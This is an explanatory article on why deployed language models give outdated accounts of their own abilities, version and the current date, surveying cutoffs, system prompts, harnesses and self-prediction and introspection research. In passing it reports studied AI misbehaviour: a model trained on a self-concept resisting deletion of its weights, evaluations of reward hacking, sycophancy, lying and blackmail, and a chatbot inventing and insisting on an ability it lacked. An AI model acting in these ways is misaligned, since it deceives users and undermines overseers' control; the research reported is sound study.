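# Stale self-knowledge in deployed language models

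## What a deployed model knows about itself, and what can change after training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, write by predicting what text comes next. Users often ask them what they can do, and some of the answers are out of date. A member of OpenAI's user forum posted one example under the title *New Web broswing GPT-4 thinks it is GPT-3*. GPT-4 had just gained the ability to browse the web, but it kept referring to itself as version 3 and quoted version 3's token limits (the amount of text it could handle at once). It opened the browser only after the user pointed out that only version 4 had one.

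That is a single post by a newcomer to the forum, but Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, describes the same kind of error. According to its *Data and Privacy* page, GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021 and OpenAI released the model in March 2023, so it is "expected behavior" for GPT-4 to name GPT-3 as the latest release. The model has no built-in way to look up which version is running. Microsoft compares the question to asking for today's weather, which the model could answer correctly only by chance.

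Stale self-knowledge is a model's belief about its own abilities, features or version that was true of an earlier system or at an earlier time but no longer is. "Belief" is a loose term here, because observers can see only that the model gives a certain answer and acts in line with it, as when GPT-4 did not use a working browser.

### Where a fact about the model can sit

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and ordinary use does not change them, even if a conversation makes it look to the user as though it does. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), a taxonomy of common errors, includes overtrust in a chatbot's apparent learning from chats. It proposes asking where a given product stores information and how it reuses that information. The same question applies to facts about the model itself.

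Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting text collected up to some date. That text includes a lot about AI systems, but the people who wrote it could not have observed this model, which was not finished yet. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes). During post-training, the developer can teach the model its name, who made it and some answers about its features. What the model learned in both stages stays fixed once the developer releases the weights.

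The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has little or no reliable information from training. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* page warns that responses don't include later events unless the model uses tools. The cutoff is less exact than a single date suggests. Amplifying's *Claude Code search stack* gives two dates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a "reliable" cutoff of August 2025 and a "training" cutoff of January 2026. A model can also give an outdated answer even when its training data included the newer fact. In Microsoft's example, a model asked who is prime minister of New Zealand is likely to answer Jacinda Ardern, yet it tends to answer correctly when asked when she stepped down, so its training data must reach at least January 2023. Microsoft notes that the frequency of a fact in the training data affects the answer. For the same reason, a model trained on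 a few pages about its own new feature could presumably still repeat the old limit.

Every model's knowledge is also already out of date at launch. GPT-4 launched eighteen months after its cutoff. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the launch of Sonnet 4.6 to 17 February 2026, about half a year after its reliable cutoff, and the launch of Claude Opus 5 to 24 July 2026, less than two months after a cutoff at the end of May. A model's knowledge then becomes more outdated for as long as the model stays in service. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a reliable cutoff of February 2025, remained Anthropic's newest small model until October 2026.

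Information newer than the training data has to reach the model as text in its context, which holds the current session's instructions, messages, tool descriptions and search results. Facts about the model usually go in the system prompt, which a developer places at the start of the context. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French edition of that model's published prompt, gives the model's name, a list of current products and an account of events in June 2026, after the training cutoff. Anthropic revises these prompts periodically, but according to its *System prompts* page, the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which outside developers' software calls the model. The same model can therefore have a correct product list in Anthropic's app but none in another developer's app.

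A tool is software that turns the model's output into an action or a lookup. Microsoft's *Transparency note* describes one that translates the mouse and keyboard actions a model generates into commands a computer can execute. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, files, memory and repeated turns. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program for software work, is an example. The model usually learns what tools it has from descriptions in its context. Outsiders may not see these descriptions. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that Anthropic's published prompts leave them out.

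| Place | What it can hold about the model | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, from pretraining | Descriptions of earlier systems | Only with new training |
| Weights, from post-training | Name, maker, trained answers about features | Only with new training |
| System prompt | Name, product list, cutoff, recent events | Whenever the developer edits it |
| Rest of the context | Tool descriptions, search results, earlier messages | Every session, often every turn |
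| Harness and settings | Nothing, unless someone writes it into the context | Whenever the developer, customer or user changes them |

The bottom row is the difficult one because the harness and its settings largely determine what the deployed system can do, and they can change overnight without any sign in the text the model receives.

The evidence so far is discouraging about whether a model could make up for this through introspection. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about their own behavior with what they did. It found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a target model's behavior better than the target's own answers did, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.24 respectively. The paper describes models as having "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model". If that is right, the theory can be no more current than the text it was learned from.

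### Four changes that outdate a self-description

Some of a model's skills come from post-training, but its pretraining text was written earlier and describes models without them. A description of a new skill enters the training data only if the developer thinks to add one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) introduce GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5 optimized for long coding tasks, in September 2025, weeks after GPT-5. Microsoft describes deep research, a product that runs many web searches and writes a cited report, as a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

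A deployed model's tools and features can also change while its weights stay the same. Claude models became generally available in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on AI models, in June 2026. Microsoft's *From single call to agents* (2026) announced web search, web fetching and tool search for them on 17 August. If a model there said it had no built-in web search, that would have been correct in July but wrong by late August. A better tool can also improve performance. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* reports that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored higher on two search benchmarks once the search tool let them filter results with code before reading them.

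Features disappear as well. OpenAI withdrew canvas, a writing and coding feature, from its GPT-5.5 models on 28 May 2026, so any trained statement that they have it would now be false. Sometimes a feature's availability depends only on a menu or a setting. OpenAI's o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 but, unlike o3, could not generate images in ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search*, an owner on Claude's team plans must switch search on before anyone in the workspace can use it.

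GPT-4 replaced earlier models, learned from text about them, and described itself as if that text applied to it. Researchers face the same problem with *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark that separates tasks a model can do alone from tasks that need a tool. Its limitations section describes the boundary as "intrinsically time-dependent" because the next generation may be able to do alone some tasks that now need a tool. A successor can also inherit its predecessor's words directly. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, so the context could contain an older model's account of itself.

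New models and other events can make a model's self-description outdated even if nothing about the system has changed. "I am the newest model" is true only until the next launch. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* asked Claude 4.6 for the newest flagship Claude model, and it named Opus 5, although Anthropic had since released Claude Fable 5.1. The model is unlikely to have learned this answer in training, since Anthropic launched its 4.6 models in February and Opus 5 in July. The answer's wording closely resembles the system prompt that Anthropic published in July, including the phrase "small number of trusted organizations" for those using a restricted model. The mistake probably came from a prompt, or a page the model found by searching, that was partly out of date.

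### Claims, denials and the test for staleness

Whether a self-description is right depends on what the deployed system can do and on what the model claims or denies.

| | Model claims the ability | Model denies the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ability present | Correct claim | False denial |
| Ability absent | False claim | Correct denial |

"Present" has to mean present in the system the user is using. Scientific American reported at GPT-4's launch that the model could process images, but OpenAI began bringing that ability to ChatGPT only in September 2023, an announcement covered in Weddington Witness' *ChatGPT gains vision*. Until then, "I can't look at pictures" was a correct denial in ChatGPT, whatever the underlying model could do. An app can also do things its model can't do alone. Opus 5 outputs only text, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but Claude's app has displayed custom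 charts and diagrams inside its answers since March 2026, so "I can't draw you a chart" would be a false denial there.

A true statement about what a model can do can become false when the model gains new tools. Willison published an article titled "ChatGPT can't access the internet, even though it really looks like it can". Given a web address, ChatGPT would produce a convincing account of a page it couldn't open, which was a false claim. In August 2024 he marked the article as no longer accurate because ChatGPT had gained browsing. "I can't open links" was now a false denial wherever browsing was available, and a model that learned from the original article alone would have learned to say it.

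An error in either false cell counts as stale only if the belief was once true, of some earlier system or at some earlier date. Many errors fail this test. ChatGPT's voice mode made up a time for a user's one-mile run and insisted that it could keep time, even after the user played it a clip of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining that it could not. Nothing in Windows Central's *I stand by my answer* suggests that an earlier voice model had a timer, so the model seems to have invented the ability. In the forum thread *Leo trying to use search tool that doesn't exist*, Claude, running in the Brave browser's assistant Leo, writes out calls to a search tool. A reply explains that Brave's test version has such a tool and the ordinary release does not. If so, the behavior suited another current version of the product rather than an earlier one, and "stale" is a poor description of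 it.

Stale self-knowledge mostly doesn't explain general overconfidence either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimated which tasks they could solve and stayed overconfident after repeated failures, though some, Claude models in particular, became substantially less so. Earlier models were usually weaker, so a model with an outdated view of itself should underestimate its abilities. Overestimates need another explanation, unless the developer has removed a feature.

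Kale and Nadadur (2025) show in *Line of Duty* that one model can both overestimate and underestimate what it can do. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write tasks that the models considered feasible or infeasible, and later gave each model 800 of its own tasks to attempt. A model was overconfident if it labeled a task feasible but declared it infeasible on the attempt, and conservative if it did the reverse. On a scale from −1 (all conservatism) to 1 (all overconfidence), the overall score was 0.90 for functional limits and −0.35 for tasks with missing or incoherent context. The method compares a model only with itself, so it cannot be used to determine which answers were true, and the models tested are now old.

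Kale and Nadadur also distinguish ethical refusals from functional limits, which matters when interpreting a model's denials. The Opus 5 prompt prohibits writing malicious code, so if the model responds to such a request with "I can't help with that," it is following a rule, and the reply doesn't show whether it could write the code. Other denials sound dated but are still correct. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* found in November 2026 that ChatGPT was still inventing citations after the move to GPT-6, so a model that warns about this is describing an old limit that still applies.

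Passing the test does not prove that outdated text caused the error. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models for questions they would probably get wrong. A small Llama model suggested asking for the capital of France, then answered correctly. A much earlier model may well have failed that question, but the Llama model may have made up a weakness because the prompt required one. An answer that cites the old version or date, as GPT-4's did, is better evidence, and so is an error that goes away when the training cutoff moves. Willison reports something close to the latter. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.6 had to state who the US president was, but the prompt for Opus 4.7, which was trained on more recent data, no longer included that line.

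A model may also repeat a stale belief because it did not search the web. In January 2026 ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, attributes the error to models being stuck at the time of their training. When Columbia University's Tow Center entered the same prompt on 5 January, ChatGPT answered correctly because it searched the web. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* concludes that the error came from "inconsistent decisions" about when to search, not from stale data. Both explanations can be true, since the weights held outdated information and ChatGPT did not run a search that could have corrected it. Marcus also thought that OpenAI had patched this failure within hours. If so, the Tow Center tested a system that had already changed.

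## Where a model's account of its own abilities comes from

When the context has no information about a model's abilities, the model has to answer questions about them from pretraining text about earlier AI systems, example answers used in fine-tuning, and whatever the developer has written about the model. None of these can contain measurements of the finished model.

### The written sources

Pretraining data contains plenty of text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to remove such text from a web corpus, and it flagged 9.3% of the data. The blocklist also caught text about fictional machines such as HAL 9000, so the share that describes what real chatbots can do must be much smaller. But the corpus had 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so even a small share is a lot of text about other systems.

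Many early ChatGPT replies began "As an AI language model, I don't have". *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traced this kind of reply in OLMo, a family of models with published training data, to fine-tuning on example answers. The paper had started from roughly the prediction that later models picked up the phrase from web pages full of copied chatbot answers. But after four trillion tokens of pretraining, the probability OLMo gave to completions of the phrase was still close to zero, although the data included the phrase. Fine-tuning then raised that probability about 200-fold using only 0.65 billion tokens. The pretrained model could already write a chatbot that denies things when a story needed one, but the denial became its own default reply only after fine-tuning.

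The completions in that test concern inner experience, so it is an inference that models learn denials of ability, such as "I can't browse the internet", in the same way. If they do, a stale denial can come from old fine-tuning answers as well as from old web pages. Old fine-tuning answers stay in use. For example, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on 2.15 million conversations, including safety examples from datasets published in 2024.

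Developers also teach the model facts about itself beyond its name. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models. The model may say this without inspecting its own architecture, only because its developer trained it to.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds material based on a developer's constitution to the pretraining data. A constitution is a document about how a model should behave, such as the one Anthropic publishes for Claude. A second model reads the constitution and writes short first-person reflections on ordinary documents. These go into the pretraining text after a special marker, and the same marker later introduces the assistant's replies. The reflections are about values. A developer could presumably add some about abilities,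 but at that stage it would have to guess what the model will be able to do.

Feedback during training comes closer to a measurement of a model's abilities. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that could infer "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" from many examples of negative feedback on its answers. But that feedback reflects the model's ability partway through training, and the model may have improved since.

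Text that isn't about AI may also affect how a model describes its abilities. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories in which a human helper has an odd trait, and the assistant took on the trait in ordinary conversations. In one set of stories, the helper starts giving harmful advice after an insult. The fine-tuned assistant first gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it once the user was rude. The experiment measured behavior, so it is only a guess that stories about modest helpers would make an assistant modest about its skills.

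### Blandfort and Pawar's prediction test

If a model's self-description comes mostly from text about other systems, the description should fit other models about as well as it fits that model. Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) by comparing models' predictions of their own behavior with predictions that did not depend on self-knowledge.

Their pool had twelve entries. Six were small to mid-size models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning (extra text a model writes to work through a problem before answering).

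Each of the nine evaluations measures a rate under multiple conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is a subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. A prediction method predicts the rate for each condition. Its score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero, as Llama 3.3 did on sycophancy by predicting 0% for every subject.

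Blandfort and Pawar used some of the conditions to choose prompts and settings, wrote down their main claims, and then scored the remaining conditions once. They left out model-evaluation pairs where the behavior was constant or too noisy to rank.

The fifteen prediction methods differ mainly in what information they use:

- Four give only a description of the situation. The simplest is direct self-report, which asks how often the model would take the action in 100 such situations.
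- Three add the model's measured rates on other conditions, and in two of them a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, makes the prediction.
- Four show the exact questions or scenarios from the evaluation.
- Two run the model on newly generated scenarios and count what it does.
- Two use only other models' behavior or other models' self-reports.

The table gives the correlations for direct self-report and for three of the methods that show the exact items.

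| Evaluation | What the rate measures | Self-report from a description | Itself, exact items | "Capable AI agents in general", exact items | Other models about themselves, exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Change in favorable decisions with a person's demographics | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| PropensityBench | Use of a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
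| Capability | Correct answers, by MMLU subject | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Reward hacking | Choice of a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| τ² policy | Forbidden changes made as an airline's agent | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| τ² transfer | Customers handed over to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
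| MASK | Lies under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mean over all scored cases | | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models' direct self-reports barely predicted their behavior, with a mean correlation of 0.04. Giving models the exact items helped, but asking the same question about capable AI agents in general worked as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves still predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. Averaging other models' measured behavior, without any self-reports, gave a correlation of 0.53.

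Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with the behavior of every model. When the models could see the exact items, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior.

A model's own track record did not help it more than it helped other models. Given the same measured rates, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the model's remaining behavior better than the model itself did, scoring 0.28 against 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 may just be better at such predictions, so in a further check the six smaller models were also given each other's records. They averaged 0.24 when predicting their own behavior and 0.25 when predicting one another's.

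Larger models did not clearly do better. The difference between frontier and smaller models in direct self-report was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which does not rule out a modest improvement.

Some results differ from the mean. On the τ² transfer evaluation, asking about the model itself worked better than asking about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar also found that answers based on the exact items added a little information beyond other models' average behavior, with a partial correlation of 0.12. Some of that information could be self-knowledge, but a model that is good at reading the items would produce it too.

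They attribute the agreement to a shared picture of AI assistants, which models learn from text about such assistants, and say that nothing in pretraining or preference tuning rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. This fits the results, but they did not vary the training text, so it remains an inference. Similar fine-tuning data at different developers might also produce the agreement. The OLMo result is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because the disclaimer became a default only in fine-tuning.

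### Predicted and measured accuracy

Of the nine evaluations, capability matters most for stale self-knowledge because it is the only one about how well a model performs. The other eight are about how a model chooses to act.

The subjects that are hard for one model are largely hard for others. Other models' average accuracy predicts a model's own pattern across subjects with a correlation of 0.83. To estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to the model, Blandfort and Pawar calculate 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with other models' behavior and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For Capability the result is about 0.04, or 4%, so this test gives a model little opportunity to show private knowledge.

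Models did surprisingly badly on the part they share. When a model predicted its accuracies from a description alone, the predictions correlated at only 0.06 with its real accuracies. Among the smaller models on the development data, these self-reports agreed with each other at 0.38 and with the model's own accuracy at 0.12. Models also did no better when Blandfort and Pawar asked them about each other by name, with predictions averaging 0.16 under a model's own name and 0.15 for the others. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did. The predictions look more like a common stereotype of what AI is good at than like independent self-assessments.

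These correlations have a blind spot. If a model underestimates its accuracy by 20 points in every subject, its correlation is still perfect, because adding or subtracting the same amount everywhere does not affect the score. A model that had learned about weaker predecessors might make just that kind of error. To see it, one needs the average difference between predicted and measured rates:

| Question about accuracy | About the model itself | About capable AI agents in general |
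|---|---|---|
| From a description | 8 points too low | 15 points too low |
| With the exact questions shown | 7 points too high | 5 points too high |

Both predictions in the top row are below the models' actual accuracy, which gives some support to the idea that old text makes models modest. But naming the model raised the prediction by 7 points, when it should have lowered it if old text made a model modest about itself in particular. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, naming the model lowered the predicted rate by 15 points on average, so the first-person answer was more flattering in both cases.

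A more complicated version of this explanation could still be true. Old text might lower a model's estimate of AI in general, and first-person framing might then raise its estimate of itself, leaving that estimate too low but not as low as its estimate of other models. Nobody has tested this account directly, and ordinary caution about stating high percentages would explain the top row just as well. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, and they call it descriptive. The bottom row is also hard to reconcile with any account based on modesty, because the models overestimated themselves once they could see the questions.

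### What models can detect about themselves

Some experiments have found that models know things about themselves that outsiders do not.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models, to predict a property of an answer they had not yet given. For example, the researchers asked a model whether its continuation of a series of numbers would be even or odd. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the task separately to see what the model did.

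Before special training, models predicted their own behavior about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new kinds of task. To find out whether the improvement came only from the examples, they also fine-tuned a second model on the first one's behavior. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35%.

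After further fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's behavior, without new examples of self-prediction, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. This is encouraging because the model's self-description partly kept up with the change, but the test covered properties like the second character of a short answer. The models could not beat the guessing baseline when predicting the length of their own response or the sentiment of a movie review they would write. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge, Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%, so Llama no longer had an advantage in predicting its own behavior.

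Betley and colleagues (2025) studied models' tendencies instead of single answers. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe and rerun that study's three settings. Fine-tuning teaches a model to prefer gambles (such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one) in one setting, to write insecure code in another, and to steer a conversation partner into saying a particular word in the third. The training examples show the behavior but never describe it.

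After training, the models can often describe what they learned. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code can state, "The code I write is insecure." When Bozoukov and colleagues reran the experiment, they altered a single layer of each model very slightly and measured the share of answers that showed awareness of the new behavior. It was 100% for risky choices, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the two target words they tried.

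Insecure code is a matter of quality, so a model's awareness that it writes such code is fairly close to knowledge of an ability. But these experiments do not test whether a model whose training made it better at programming would also report the improvement without being trained on text about it. They also instill one strong habit at a time, whereas ordinary training changes thousands of things at once. The awareness did not carry over between settings, either. Bozoukov and colleagues could produce it by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, but the pattern for risky choices had almost nothing in common with the pattern for insecure code. When they used one setting's pattern in the other, at most 22% of answers showed awareness.

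Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, intervened more directly in a model's internal activity. He recorded the activity when a Claude model read "Tell me about" and a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that one concept. In a different prompt, he told the model that researchers might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one, and he added the pattern while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept.

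Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, so the successes were not lucky guesses. Lindsey still calls the ability "highly unreliable". Models with only pretraining showed no net ability at the task. Some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests, so a model's reports about its internal activity depend partly on how post-training taught it to answer such questions.

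These findings don't conflict much with Blandfort and Pawar's, because they concern different kinds of self-prediction. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by partly running the task internally and reading off a property of the result, which can work when the result is one word. Blandfort and Pawar offer a related hypothesis to explain the limits of self-prediction. The computation that produces the next answer contains properties of that answer, but no single computation contains a rate across many situations. If this hypothesis is right, a model has no internal quantity to use when someone asks how good it is at accounting or whether it could finish a week-long programming project.

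A model needs information about the right answer, as well as about itself, to predict whether its own answer will be correct. Even perfect introspection could not reveal a change in the harness, such as a newly connected browser.

Blandfort and Pawar found something like the internal run-through in their development data. They showed models the exact exam questions and asked how a different, named model would do. The predictions fit the answering model's own results (0.28) better than those of the model it was asked about (0.21). Apparently a model starts to work on a question as it reads it, and its own difficulties affect the prediction no matter which model the prediction is about. The advantage they had seen on this evaluation in the development data almost vanished in the final test, so the evidence is weak, but this effect would explain how a model can have some access to itself and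 still give a generic answer.

### Adding and removing text about AI

The most direct way to test whether models get their self-image from old text is to change the text they are trained on. Tice and colleagues did this to study a different question, whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI make models behave badly. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on four corpora that differed only in their AI-related content. The first was ordinary web text, and the second had most of the discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems made harmful choices in one corpus and good choices in the other.

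They then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, meaning the one that goes against what its developers or users want:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
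| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected how these models acted when prompted as an AI assistant, and some of the effect survived post-training. With a system prompt that asked for good behavior, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But post-training can also reverse an effect, since the model with harmful examples ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. If beliefs about ability work similarly, text about weak chatbots could influence a finished assistant, but its effect would be hard to predict from the text alone.

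Tice and colleagues measured models' personality traits, choices between actions, and scores on capability benchmarks. They did not measure what models believe about their own abilities, and the benchmark scores don't show this because they measure only the abilities themselves.

*Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about the people who use AI assistants. The models came to endorse the claims in their documents, and measurements of their internal activity indicated that they represented those claims as truer than competing ones. Their stated beliefs shifted even when documents describing hostile users made up only 1% of the training tokens. These beliefs were about users, not the models' own abilities, but the results show that a small share of the training text can be enough to change what a model states as fact.

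*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on statements about what they are. One version learned that it is its weights and ends when they no longer exist. The training text contained no preferences or actions, yet this version rejected the deletion of its weights 45 percentage points more often than the original model did. So a plain description of what a model is can change its decisions. The reported results concern deletion and continuity, so they don't show whether a description of what a model can do would have a similar effect, such as making it turn down tasks it could finish.

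*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes closest to testing beliefs about ability. It describes models trained on reactions that fit a positive or negative belief about oneself, such as being worthy or worthless. Models with negative beliefs and models with positive ones differed in confidence and in how readily they gave up on hard problems. Their accuracy on factual questions, however, differed by at most 2.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and by 1.5 to 5.5 points in Qwen3 8B. Confidence can therefore change while factual knowledge stays almost the same, which would have to be true for a stale belief to hold a capable model back. But in training, the model was told that it was an ordinary person talking to a counselor, and the beliefs were about worth, so applying the result to an assistant's view of its own skills is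 another inference.

A more direct test could start with the models that Tice and colleagues have shared, including the one trained with most discussion of AI removed. Researchers could ask that model and the ordinary one to predict their accuracy in various subjects, then compare the predictions with their real scores. Models this small may not give sensible answers. If they do, and the model trained on less text about AI makes higher or more accurate predictions, that would be the first direct evidence that text about older systems lowers a model's estimate of its own abilities.

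## How training fixes a model's sense of the present date

A model that has learned "chatbots can't open web pages" could in principle infer that the statement may be out of date. It would need to estimate when people wrote its training text, what the date is now, and how quickly AI systems improve. If it treats the end of its training data as the present, it doesn't account for the time since then and has no reason to doubt an old limit. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that period grew to more than a year and a half.

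A language model has no clock. Unless the context supplies a date, the model relies on the sense of the date it learned in training, which depends partly on the actual age of the training text.

### Old text behind a recent cutoff

A stated cutoff usually gives the date of the newest training text, but most of the text is older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) looked for the date that best fits a model's knowledge, which they call the effective cutoff. It can differ between sources of training text. In their example, a model with a stated cutoff in 2023 gives tax advice based on the 2022 tax code.

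"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" measured each model's perplexity on monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it tends to be low for text that resembles the training data. The paper defines a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month with the lowest average perplexity.

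For three older model families trained on a dataset called the Pile, the method gave March 2020, which is the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The training data for RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first Llama model, included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model fit versions from mid-2019 best. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

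Much of that old text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. A crawl made in 2023 still picks up copies of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. Developers' deduplication software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so an old version of an article can appear many times while the current version appears once. The Pile dataset included its Wikipedia copy three times. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile had an earlier effective cutoff than one trained on the original.

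Text about AI may have the same problem. A 2023 list of ChatGPT's limitations can stay online, where other sites copy it and later crawls collect it again. But people also write much more about AI than they used to, which would shift the balance toward newer text. Cheng and colleagues studied Wikipedia and New York Times articles, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

### The year implied by verb tense

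In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) use verb tense to estimate which year a model treats as the present. They give the model the words "In 1960 there" and check which verb it predicts next. If "was" is likely, the model treats 1960 as past. They repeat this for other years to find where the predicted tense changes.

For each year y, p(past) is the combined probability of "was" and "were", and p(future) is the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will". Present-tense verbs count toward p(future) because they can describe future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The associative current year is the earliest tested year for which p(past) < p(future).

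Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Prompt | was | were | is | are | will | p(past) | p(future) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| In 2022 there | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| In 2023 there | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| In 2024 there | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

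This model's associative current year is 2023. The remaining probability in each row goes to other words.

The researchers measured 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained) with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The associative year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The associative year was too early for eight models, right for four and a year late for one.

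The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, because Cheng and colleagues measured which version of Wikipedia a model knows best, not when its training data ends. RedPajama's training data runs to 2023, its verb tenses change at 2021, and its knowledge of Wikipedia best matches 2019. All three dates can be correct, but a single published cutoff doesn't show that they differ.

The associative year seems to come directly from word statistics. OLMo 2, a later generation of the open OLMo models, is pretrained first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, curated one. The associative year of the 1-billion-parameter version was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each tense follows "In [year] there" in samples of the training text. The year estimated from these counts alone was 2020 for the first stage and 2024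 for the second.

A model can get the tense right and still be badly out of date on facts. The same researchers asked OLMo 2 about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time, an answer that was once correct but out of date by then 81% of the time, and a made-up answer the rest of the time. Fine-tuned versions refused to answer 54% of the questions. The newest AI model also changes regularly, so these results suggest that a model asked to name it may give one released well before its own cutoff.

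### The year a model states

A model's declarative current year is the year it gives when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues ask this in ten ways, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and average the answers, rounding to a whole year. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers give them unfinished sentences to complete.

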